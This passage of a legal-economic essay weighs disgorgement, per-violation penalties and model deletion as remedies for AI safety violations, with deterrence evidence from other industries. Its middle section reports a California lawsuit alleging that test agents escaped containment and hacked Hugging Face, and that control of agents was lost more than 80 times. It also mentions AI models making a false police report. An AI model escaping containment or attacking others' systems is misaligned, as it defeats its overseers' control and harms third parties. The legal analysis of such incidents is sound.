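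That case resembles an early AI release because the company profited from acting before it had done what the law required. A court could take the same approach without a new statute, presuming that the gain is the full margin from the early weeks and leaving the developer to disprove it. California's section 12527.6 has no rule on the burden of proof, so California courts would have to decide whether to follow the federal approach.

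A claim can fail because it is filed too late, even when the evidence is good. California allows four years for an unfair-competition case, and the FTC generally has three years to start the proceedings that lead to redress. If a developer trained a model on insecure servers in 2027 and an employee revealed it in 2033, both periods would normally have expired, although California courts sometimes count only from when the victim could have discovered the wrong. The SEC could still sue if the developer had deliberately misled investors about its security. Violations discovered too late count as undetected in the formula F ≥ G/p, so short time limits raise the penalty needed to deter.

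The last hurdle is apportionment, which means separating the profit due to the violation from the profit due to lawful work. The leading American example is *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), which concerned a film that had copied parts of a play. The Supreme Court approved an award of one-fifth of the film's net profits because much of the film's success came from its stars and production. The Court accepted a reasonable estimate and didn't require mathematical exactness.

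If a developer trained a model partly on unlawfully obtained data, a court could take only the share of profits attributable to that data. If the model earned $1 billion and experts attributed a fifth of its value to the data, disgorgement would be $200 million. If the developer skipped a test to release the model weeks early, the court can use the dates to take the extra profit from those weeks and leave the rest. Gains from a security breach during training are harder for the state to recover, because almost all of the model's value comes from lawful engineering and the developer may have saved only the price of better servers.

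## What does California want OpenAI to give up?

A California court may soon have to decide what a developer gains from unsafe testing. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over how the company develops and tests its models. It is the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own.

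In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

OpenAI accepts that the attack happened, so the dispute is about whether the company broke the law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but leaves them off during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

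According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

No court appears to have ruled on any of these allegations as of early December 2026. The latest public development seems to be Bonta's 22 November newsletter, in which he repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth ahead of safety, as reported in The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

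### Claims and remedies

The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim covers OpenAI's safety statements and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

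Bonta wants an injunction that would make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants restitution, disgorgement and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

A customer who paid because of a false safety statement might qualify for restitution. Hugging Face probably wouldn't, because its losses from the attack aren't money that OpenAI received.

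Disgorgement depends on the first claim, because Section 12527.6 allows it for unfair competition and false advertising. If the state won only on nuisance, it couldn't use that section to take OpenAI's profits. A nuisance ruling could still be expensive, because a court can make a defendant pay to remove the danger. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes. But that kind of payment depends on the cost of the clean-up, not on how much the defendant earned.

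Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognised (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked extensively since July to understand and address the problem.

Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is industry-wide. Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes incidents involving Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups seek only an injunction. Bonta may also sue other companies later, since he said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI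 Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Even so, OpenAI's reply does little to reduce its gain, because OpenAI would have saved the cost of the safeguards even if every lab skipped them. The reply may help more on liability, because a court could hesitate to call a practice unfair when the whole industry follows it.

### Counting violations at $2,500 each

At $2,500 each, 400 violations would add up to $1 million and 400,000 to $1 billion. The state wants the penalty from each of the two defendants it has named, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court held both liable for every violation, 200 and 200,000 violations would be enough to reach those totals.

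The total therefore depends mostly on what the court counts.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading safety statement (invented number) | 400,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion |

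Counting agents instead of incidents would make the penalty larger, but still tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting this way would also be strange, because one decision by OpenAI's staff could put any number of agents to work.

The deception claim could bring much larger penalties. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false statements. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each deceptive communication, half the maximum.

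To win $1 billion from OpenAI, the state would have to show that the company misled 400,000 people, or about 1% of Californians. OpenAI could reply that hardly any of its customers read what it publishes about internal test environments. Patients and doctors had an obvious reason to read a brochure about an implant, but someone using ChatGPT to write a cover letter has little reason to look up how OpenAI contains its experimental models. Even if the state proved that 400,000 people were misled, the judge could set the penalty below $2,500 per violation.

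The state may also have limited its own penalties by leaving the false-advertising law out of the caption of its OpenAI complaint, perhaps because statements about internal testing are hard to describe as advertising. That law carries its own penalty of up to $2,500, so citing it alongside the Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek up to twice as much for the same statement. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* cited both laws against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia.

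### What OpenAI gained from tests that sold nothing

The penalties could be so small that disgorgement may matter more. But nobody paid OpenAI for the July test, so the state needs a theory of how unsafe testing made the company money.

The simplest theory is that OpenAI saved money on security. The state would have to prove which safeguards the law required, when OpenAI should have had them, and what they would have cost. Suppose OpenAI built a $100 million secure test environment a year late and skipped $50 million of monitoring during that year. At a 10% discount rate, the delay saved about $9 million, so the total gain was about $59 million before tax.

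OpenAI's spending since July would help with this estimate. The company says it is investing "significantly more" in safeguards, including more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's rules of evidence generally don't let a plaintiff use later improvements to prove a defendant was at fault, but the state could argue it is using them only to price the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that nobody knew in early 2026 that such safeguards were necessary, or that money it didn't spend isn't a profit. The second answer is economically weak because an avoided cost is a gain.

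The second theory, that OpenAI developed models faster, best fits the state's accusation that the company put rapid development ahead of safety. The state would have to show that safe testing would have delayed a product, and by how long. It might use internal schedules or the length of OpenAI's training pauses after the attack as evidence. In the earlier example of a model released eight weeks early, each week brought about $48 million in extra margin. If safe testing would have delayed a similar model by three weeks, the gain would be about $144 million.

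OpenAI could argue that it would have built the safeguards alongside its other work, without delaying any launch. It could also point out that the attack delayed its work. If the pauses and the investigation cost $200 million, OpenAI lost $56 million overall, and a court that deducted those costs would have no profit to take.

That deduction would be fair if the July test were the only unsafe one. But a developer that runs many unsafe tests keeps the gain from every test in which nothing goes wrong. For disgorgement to deter, the state would have to claim the gain from OpenAI's testing practices as a whole. The complaint could support such a claim, because it alleges that OpenAI consistently went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

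Under the third theory, the state would claim part of the revenue from models that the unsafe tests improved. The models in the Hugging Face attack included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The state would need to show that what OpenAI learned from the tests went into a model that customers paid for. This is easier to show for a training run, which changes the model, than for an evaluation, which only measures it. The July incident happened during an evaluation, and OpenAI could say that what it learned was how dangerous its models were.

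The state would also have to separate what unsafe testing added from what the same tests would have added in a secure environment. If the results would have been the same, OpenAI could have made all its sales lawfully. Its gain would then be only the money it saved by not using a secure environment and the value of any delay it avoided, which the first two theories already cover. The third theory therefore adds something only if OpenAI could not have run the tests safely at all. In that case, a court might have to estimate a share of the profit, as in the *Sheldon* film case.

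The state could avoid these problems by tying the profit to OpenAI's safety statements instead of its tests. If OpenAI earned a margin of $5 billion after making the statements, and 1% of that came from customers who would have gone elsewhere if they had known the truth, the gain would be $50 million. The state could support the estimate with customer surveys or contracts in which business customers asked about security. OpenAI would probably respond that customers choose a model for its abilities and price. A court would also have to decide whether to include customers outside California.

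Faster development is probably the strongest of these theories, because it could account for a large gain and matches what the state says OpenAI did wrong. Saved spending is easier to prove, but the amount may be too small to matter to OpenAI.

All of these estimates need evidence that OpenAI holds. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. With the case in court, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to hand over budgets and launch plans. The state's task would be easier if the court also adopted the burden-shifting approach from *SEC v. First City Financial*.

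### Why the state used general law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It doesn't cite SB 53, so the state is apparently not seeking that law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies could describe such a breach if those policies were part of its safety framework.

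The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times the maximum for one violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of the 80 losses of control violated OpenAI's framework, penalties could reach $80 million under SB 53, compared with $200,000 from one defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. It is surprising that the state left out the larger penalty, though it could ask to add the SB 53 claim later.

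California may be using the general law partly because a violation of SB 53 would be harder to prove. SB 53 doesn't prescribe how a developer must contain a model during a test, so the state would have to identify a specific promise in OpenAI's framework and show that the company broke it. That is difficult if OpenAI is withholding details of the incidents. Under the general law, the state can argue that the testing was unfair even if OpenAI kept every promise.

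SB 53's reporting duty may not help either. The law treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software company would not normally injure anyone, so it would have to qualify another way, for example under the provision on models that deceive their developers.

The general law also covers earlier conduct. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the complaint describes safety assurances that OpenAI gave over several years, and the state has four years to bring an unfair-competition claim. Disgorgement is available under the general law but not under SB 53, and the general law would be more likely to remain in force if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

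Bonta's choice is consistent with his earlier position. In January 2025, months before SB 53 passed, his office published advice that existing state laws, including the Unfair Competition Law, applied to AI companies. But developers can't tell from the word "unfair" which safeguards are enough. A large disgorgement order under such a vague standard could make them overcautious or lead them to say less in public about safety.

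### Florida's case and the federal investigation

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, over ChatGPT's effect on users, especially children. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks damages, an injunction, disgorgement and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that maximum, Florida would need 100 violations to reach $1 million and 100,000 to reach $1 billion, a quarter as many as California would need from one defendant.

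Florida may also find it easier than California to identify a profit. California has to start from tests that had no customers, whereas Florida objects to a product that OpenAI sells and can start from what Floridians paid for ChatGPT. Florida would still have to separate the profit due to the alleged violations from the rest, since many customers presumably got what they wanted.

The other major difference is that Florida is suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as five OpenAI companies. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accused Altman and the company of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. No court appears to have published a ruling on those allegations. If Florida won against Altman, he could owe money himself, which might deter an executive who would regard a company fine as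 a business expense. Any disgorgement would presumably depend on his personal gains, such as a rise in the value of any shares he held.

California's complaint names no individuals, but it includes 100 unnamed defendants, called "Does", whom the state can identify later. The state could name executives among them if the evidence supported it.

The FTC is investigating the industry as a whole. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An investigation isn't an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case.

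If the FTC sued OpenAI for deceiving customers, it would have less power than California to take the company's profits because of *AMG*, but it could still seek the deletion of a model in a settlement.

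## Does deleting a model deter better than taking money?

A regulator can make a developer delete a model without anyone calculating what the model earned. A court would only need to know which model to delete, whereas California needs OpenAI's budgets, launch plans and customer records to take the company's profits. The developer would lose the model and any profit it would have made from it later.

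Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, gives two reasons why deletion might deter better than a fine. A regulator that can't value the gain may set the fine too low. A company can also pay a fine and keep using the model, and the model may help train the next one. But deletion doesn't take back what the model has already earned, and the developer may lose far more or less than it gained from the violation.

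### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC first ordered a company to delete its algorithms in 2019, and it has since done so mainly in privacy cases.

| Company and year of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data through an app that claimed not to take identifying information | The data and any algorithms that came from it |
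| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos from closed accounts | Models developed with the photos or face data at issue |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | Models developed with that data |
| Ring, 2023 | Giving staff and contractors access to videos from customers' homes | Older recordings and models developed from reviewing them |
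| Rite Aid, 2024 | Using face recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable precautions against false matches | Photos and videos from the system, and any models derived from them |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Selling sensitive location data | The data and models developed with it |

We can learn little about deterrence from the orders. Cambridge Analytica had already shut down when the FTC filed its complaint, according to Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), so deletion did it no harm. Nearly all the other companies settled and agreed to their orders, and no court has ruled on whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that refuses. Wilf-Townsend thinks the Supreme Court's limits on the FTC's money remedies don't apply, because deletion prevents future use of a model and involves no payment.

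A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses both articles and suggests that FTC commissioners may have promoted deletion to replace the money remedies the agency lost in 2021. That may explain why the FTC used deletion more often afterwards, but not why it started using it in 2019. That year, Commissioner Rohit Chopra complained that a fine against YouTube would leave Google with an algorithm that unlawfully collected data had made more valuable.

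The FTC doesn't always demand deletion. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them for training. The settlement stopped Amazon from using deleted recordings in future models, but let it keep the models it had already trained. A developer therefore can't assume it will lose a model trained on unlawful data.

Regulators elsewhere have also used the remedy. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users would run short of funds. Alipay had built it with the data of about 40 million people who hadn't properly consented to its transfer, as Lee reports.

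### When the loss is far larger than the gain

The FTC's orders cover any model that came "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful document among trillions of words is enough to require deleting the model. Under this rule, OpenAI could have to delete its main models because of a single 500-word blog post. Ordinary disgorgement would take only the profit that came from the post, which would be close to nothing.

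Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and 0.1% of its training data was unlawful. If all the data contributed equally, the developer gained $1 million from the unlawful part, and deleting the model would cost it 1,000 times as much. By the formula F ≥ G/p, a penalty that large is needed to deter the violation only if the state punishes no more than one such violation in 1,000.

The gain could be much larger if the unlawful data was unusually valuable. If the data consisted of medical records and the model's main customers were hospitals, the records might account for a fifth of the model's value. The developer would then gain $200 million, and deletion would cost it five times as much. That would be about the right penalty if the state caught one violator in five.

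The threat of deletion can also distort settlements. If the owner of one unlawfully used document had a 5% chance of getting the $1 billion model deleted, the developer would have reason to pay up to $50 million to settle, even if the document was worth $100. Wilf-Townsend expects private plaintiffs to use this leverage more freely than public agencies would.

He would have courts first estimate roughly how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually appropriate. If very little does, a court should need another strong reason, such as repeated and knowing violations, or continuing harm that a milder order wouldn't stop. He compares the innocent developer to someone who mistakenly builds a little way onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money if removing it would be very expensive.

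The Jotwell review objects that this test could bring back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. That criticism is fair in close cases, such as the medical records. But a court doesn't need an exact figure to see that a blog post contributed almost nothing to a general-purpose model.

### Wrongs in creating a model and harms from using it

Lee argues that regulators use one name for two different remedies. The first aims to take away what a company gained through a wrong in creating a model, such as training on data it obtained by deception. The second responds to harm from a model's use and resembles a product recall, which a regulator can justify even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong, because the aim is to get a dangerous product off the market.

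An order to delete a model may have little effect on the company responsible. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought its face-recognition system from outside suppliers and wasn't in the business of building models, so it had little to lose when the FTC ordered it to delete any models developed from its photos. Much of the harm also came from people's decisions, as when an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, which probably affected the company more.

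Deletion can also punish a company that did nothing wrong. If a data supplier breaks the law but assures a developer that the data is lawful, the developer loses its model while the supplier loses nothing. Deletion would therefore give the supplier no added reason to obey the law.

### Does deletion fit safety violations?

Lee and Wilf-Townsend write mainly about privacy, copyright and discrimination, but their reasoning can extend to safety rules. Deletion fits best when the law forbade a training run altogether. Without the violation there would be no model, so the whole model is part of the gain. Deletion also works when the developer has never sold the model and has no profits for a court to take.

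The case for deleting a model is weaker if the developer could have trained the same model lawfully. A developer that started training three months before it would have received authorisation gained only those three months. In the earlier example of a $1 billion training run on insecure servers, the developer saved only $50 million and ten weeks. Deleting that model would cost the developer far more than it gained, which is hard to justify unless thieves or spies could still steal the model and the developer refused to secure it.

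When a developer releases a model without finishing a required test, the right court order depends on the result of the test. Halden trained its model lawfully, so if the model passes, there is no reason to destroy it. If the model fails but Halden can fix the problem, the court can keep it off the market until Halden fixes it. Deletion makes sense as a kind of recall if the model has a dangerous ability that nobody can remove or control.

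Deleting a model is a poor remedy for insecure testing. If a court ordered OpenAI to delete the models it was evaluating during the Hugging Face attack, the test environment would remain insecure, and the company could test its next model there. An injunction to secure the environment would address the problem directly. Deletion would make more sense if the insecure activity was a training run that improved the model, but the court would still have to consider whether the developer could have done the same training safely.

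### What a developer keeps after deletion

A deletion order usually binds only the parties to the case. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Llama, a model whose weights Meta has released for anyone to download. A court could order Meta to delete its own copies, but not the millions that other people hold, which makes deletion less useful for preventing harm. But he points out that it may be unfair to let a developer keep the benefit of a violation just because it made the harm worse by spreading the model.

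A developer could also keep smaller models that it had trained on the deleted model's outputs. If the original violation concerned data, the FTC's wording would probably cover these smaller models, because they too would derive partly from that data. An order that named only the original model might not cover them. Neither order would apply to a model that another company had trained on the same outputs.

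A company that deletes a model keeps what its engineers learned from building it. Suppose the company spent $1 billion on experiments and then $2 billion on the final training run. After deletion, it could repeat the run for $2 billion without repeating the experiments. It would also keep the revenue from past sales, any customers who moved to its other models, and the money it raised from investors while the model was successful.

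The cost of deletion therefore depends heavily on its timing. In the earlier example, the company gained $405 million by releasing a model eight weeks early, and the model brought in about $48 million a week in extra margin. Suppose the model would stay on sale for two years, and retraining it would cost $2 billion and take 20 weeks. If a court ordered deletion after six months, the company would probably retrain the model, at a total cost of about $3 billion including lost margin. If the order came after 18 months, retraining would no longer be worthwhile, and the company would lose the last six months of extra margin, about $1.25 billion, while an order after two years would cost it almost nothing.

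If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty needed to deter this violation is $1.62 billion. Deletion alone would cost the developer that much only if the court ordered it within about 16 months of the release. A developer could therefore weaken the penalty by prolonging the case, but delay wouldn't reduce a disgorgement order that included interest.

### The cost to users

Deletion also harms businesses that built products on the model. Lee notes that switching to another model is fairly easy for a customer that has only written instructions for the deleted one, but costs more for a customer that has trained it further on its own data. If 10,000 business customers each spent $50,000 on replacing the model, they would lose $500 million, more than the developer gained from the early release. Disgorgement would at least transfer money to the state or to victims, whereas deletion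 destroys something valuable without paying anyone.

Wilf-Townsend would have judges consider the effects on third parties before ordering deletion. This is sensible, but it means developers of the most widely used models have the least reason to fear deletion. If courts ordered deletion in only one in ten of the cases the state won, a $3 billion loss would add an average of $300 million to the penalty in each successful case, which is less than the developer's gain.

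### Suspension, retraining and limited bans

A court can make a violation costly without destroying the model. The amounts below are for the same early release, with each order made six months later. They are based on the assumptions that new customers bring in a fifth of the model's extra margin and that a company ordered to retrain its model can sell the old version in the meantime.

| Order | Cost to the company | Compared with the $405 million gain |
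|---|---|---|
| No new customers for eight weeks | $77 million | About a fifth |
| Suspension until the company completes the eight-week test | $405 million | The same |
| Retraining | $2 billion | About five times |
| Deletion, followed by retraining | About $3 billion | About seven times |

Retraining is expensive and wouldn't correct an early release, because the company could train the same model again and still not know whether it was safe. Retraining is a better remedy when a model was trained on unlawful data. Even then, a court might prefer a cheaper change, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs or "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. Wilf-Townsend warns that unlearning methods don't remove information perfectly and can make a model perform worse.

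A limited ban disrupts users less because it can let existing customers keep using the model. It can also target only dangerous features, for example by stopping sales of one that carries out cyberattacks. But a company that earns most of its money from existing customers or harmless features would keep most of its gain.

Suspension fits an early release best. The company loses eight weeks of extra margin, or $385 million, and pays for the $20 million test it skipped. Nobody has to calculate the gain, because the company loses about as many weeks of sales as it wrongly gained. However, the loss only roughly matches the gain. If weekly sales had doubled since the release, the suspension would cost $790 million, and if most customers had moved to a newer model, it would cost very little. Customers would also need time to arrange a substitute, although they could return to the model once it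 passed the test.

Like disgorgement, suspension deters too little if some violators escape punishment. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, a suspension would have to last about 32 weeks to deter. A court would struggle to justify the last 24 of those weeks on safety grounds if the model had already passed its test. It could instead end the suspension after eight weeks and impose a money penalty of about $1.2 billion to make up the difference, if the law allowed one that large.

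## Have penalties worked in other high-risk industries?

Regulators don't appear to have fined any frontier developers under the new AI laws, so nobody can yet observe how developers respond to these fines. But governments have fined polluters and careless employers for decades, and economists have measured how those companies and neighbouring ones responded. Some of this research helps separate the effect of a penalty's size from the effects of inspections and publicity.

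### Fines at paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharges of organic waste and suspended solids, and had to report them every month, so the records show violations even in months when no inspector visited.

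Fines were rare and mostly small. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for the mills' 423 violations. If each fine was for a single violation, each violation carried about a 6% chance of a fine and an expected penalty of roughly $2,700.

Shimshack and Ward estimate that a fine on one mill reduced violations in the following year by 67% at that mill and by 64% at the other mills in the state. In the second year, the reduction common to all mills shrank to about 27%.

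An expected penalty of $2,700 is too small to explain this. Shimshack and Ward argue that mills don't know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to their neighbours. A fine on one mill makes the managers of every other mill raise their estimate of p, the chance of punishment in the condition F ≥ G/p, and perhaps of F as well.

Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced a mill's violations over the next year, but by much less than a fine did. Inspections may still be important, because regulators already visited each mill about once a year, and the study measures the effect of one more visit, not the effect of stopping visits.

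Regulators' choice of when to impose fines probably explains little of the drop. Violations might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad few months, but unusual spells at a mill faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Mills under threat might also have falsified their reports, though the study found no sign that reported compliance changed when an inspector was present, and employees who lied could go to prison. A bigger limitation may be that the estimate depends on a small number of events, because only eight of the 23 regulators imposed any fines.

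### Does a larger fine deter more than another inspection?

The paper-mill study can't show how much the size of a fine matters. Shimshack and Ward ran their analysis once using only whether the state had imposed a fine and once using the amount. The two versions predict almost the same drop in violations, 64% and 61%. But most of the variation in the amounts is between years with a fine and years without one, so the data are little help in judging whether a $500,000 fine deters more than a $50,000 fine.

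*The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) comes closer to isolating the effect of penalty size. It compares violations before and after a rule change that raised the maximum penalty, and according to Shimshack and Ward, it found fewer violations afterwards. The study had no data on the penalties companies paid, so it tests the threat of a larger fine. The difference may also reflect other changes that happened at the same time.

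It is unclear whether companies respond equally to a larger fine and a greater chance of punishment. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, notes that earlier studies reached different conclusions about which matters more, and that studies of real regulators had estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them.

The effect of publicity is easier to isolate because of an internal rule at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009 OSHA began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. A factory with a $41,000 penalty was probably similar to one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure how publicity affected other workplaces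 nearby.

A press release about one workplace's violations led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), reports this as 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. It compares the effect with research on direct inspections, which reduce later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. So publicity about a neighbour's violations apparently reduced violations more than an inspection did. Serious injuries also fell.

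According to the published study, OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of a single press release. The 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40, so the equivalent number of inspections is less certain than the finding itself. Either number matters because OSHA has few inspectors. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate.

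Publicity seems to have worked mainly because employers feared how their workers would respond. In the 2017 draft, employers improved only where unions were strong, presumably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Customers can also respond. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised its violations. Johnson adds in slides from 2022 that publicity had a larger effect in areas with robust local newspapers.

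| What changed | What happened to violations | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A state fined at least one mill | 64% fewer across the state in the next year, apart from the fined mill's extra response | Shimshack and Ward |
| A regulator issued a formal warning without a fine | No detectable change | Shimshack and Ward |
| A regulator inspected a mill one more time | A smaller drop at that mill, which faded after a year | Shimshack and Ward |
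| The maximum penalty rose | Fewer violations | Stafford |
| OSHA publicised one employer's violations | 73% fewer at similar workplaces within five kilometres | Johnson |

The rows aren't fully independent. OSHA's press releases announced fines, so a manager who read one learned about the penalty as well as the bad publicity. Both the fine and the press release usually depended on someone detecting the violation first.

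### What the reviews of corporate punishment find

Reviews that pool many studies are less encouraging about punishment. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime, including civil violations. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, was the only policy that significantly deterred companies when used alone, though not in every type of study. Combining several policies deterred companies more consistently.

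*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier review by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), reports an average correlation of 0.083 between punishment and better compliance across ten results on companies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.18, so the true correlation could be zero. For combinations of policies, the average across six results was 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22.

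These two intervals overlap almost completely. The estimate for punishment narrowly missed the usual test of significance and the estimate for combinations narrowly passed it, which is not good evidence that punishment fails and combinations succeed. Both effects are small on average.

The averages could also hide large effects in particular settings, because they mix different offences, countries and penalties. A study that follows only the punished company would miss the response of its neighbours, which was most of the effect at the paper mills. However, Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker methods tended to report stronger deterrence, which is a reason to distrust some of the positive results. The research organisation 3ie, which grades reviews of policy evidence, gave Schell-Busey and colleagues' review a low confidence rating.

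None of this research isolates the effect of disgorgement. A study that did would need to compare similar companies under similar rules, where courts took the gains from some and imposed ordinary fines on others. The closest evidence on penalties tied to gains comes from individual cases such as Volkswagen and Boeing.

### When a small fine acts as a price

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to stop. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing.

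| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. That time was cheap compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

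Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The original contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. Parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centres removed the fine.

Later evidence suggests that the design of the fine matters. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents in 2013. Late arrivals fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents, explained the burden on staff, and set fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort. The figures compare one year with the next, so something else may have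 contributed to the drop.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the Haifa situation in an online survey. In their initial results, fines reduced how often people expected to be late. Survey answers are weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa, but the result is a reason not to treat the Haifa finding as a general law.

Guilt is probably the part of the Haifa result that applies least to companies. Managers usually have a duty to make money, and they compare costs more deliberately than a parent who is running late. Still, some engineers follow safety rules because they think it is right, and they might lose arguments with colleagues once the company can describe a breach as a $1 million expense.

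The explanation about information applies better. After the regulator fined a paper mill, operators of neighbouring mills learned that it was willing to act and might act again, whereas the parents who were fined learned that nothing worse would follow. A low, fixed penalty is therefore most likely to act as a price when it is the only penalty.

### Volkswagen and the cost of an unlikely discovery

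Volkswagen stood to gain a lot from cheating on emissions tests, and both the chance of detection and the likely fine seemed small. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that its staff had realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that both met American limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. They instead installed software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. The EPA said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road.

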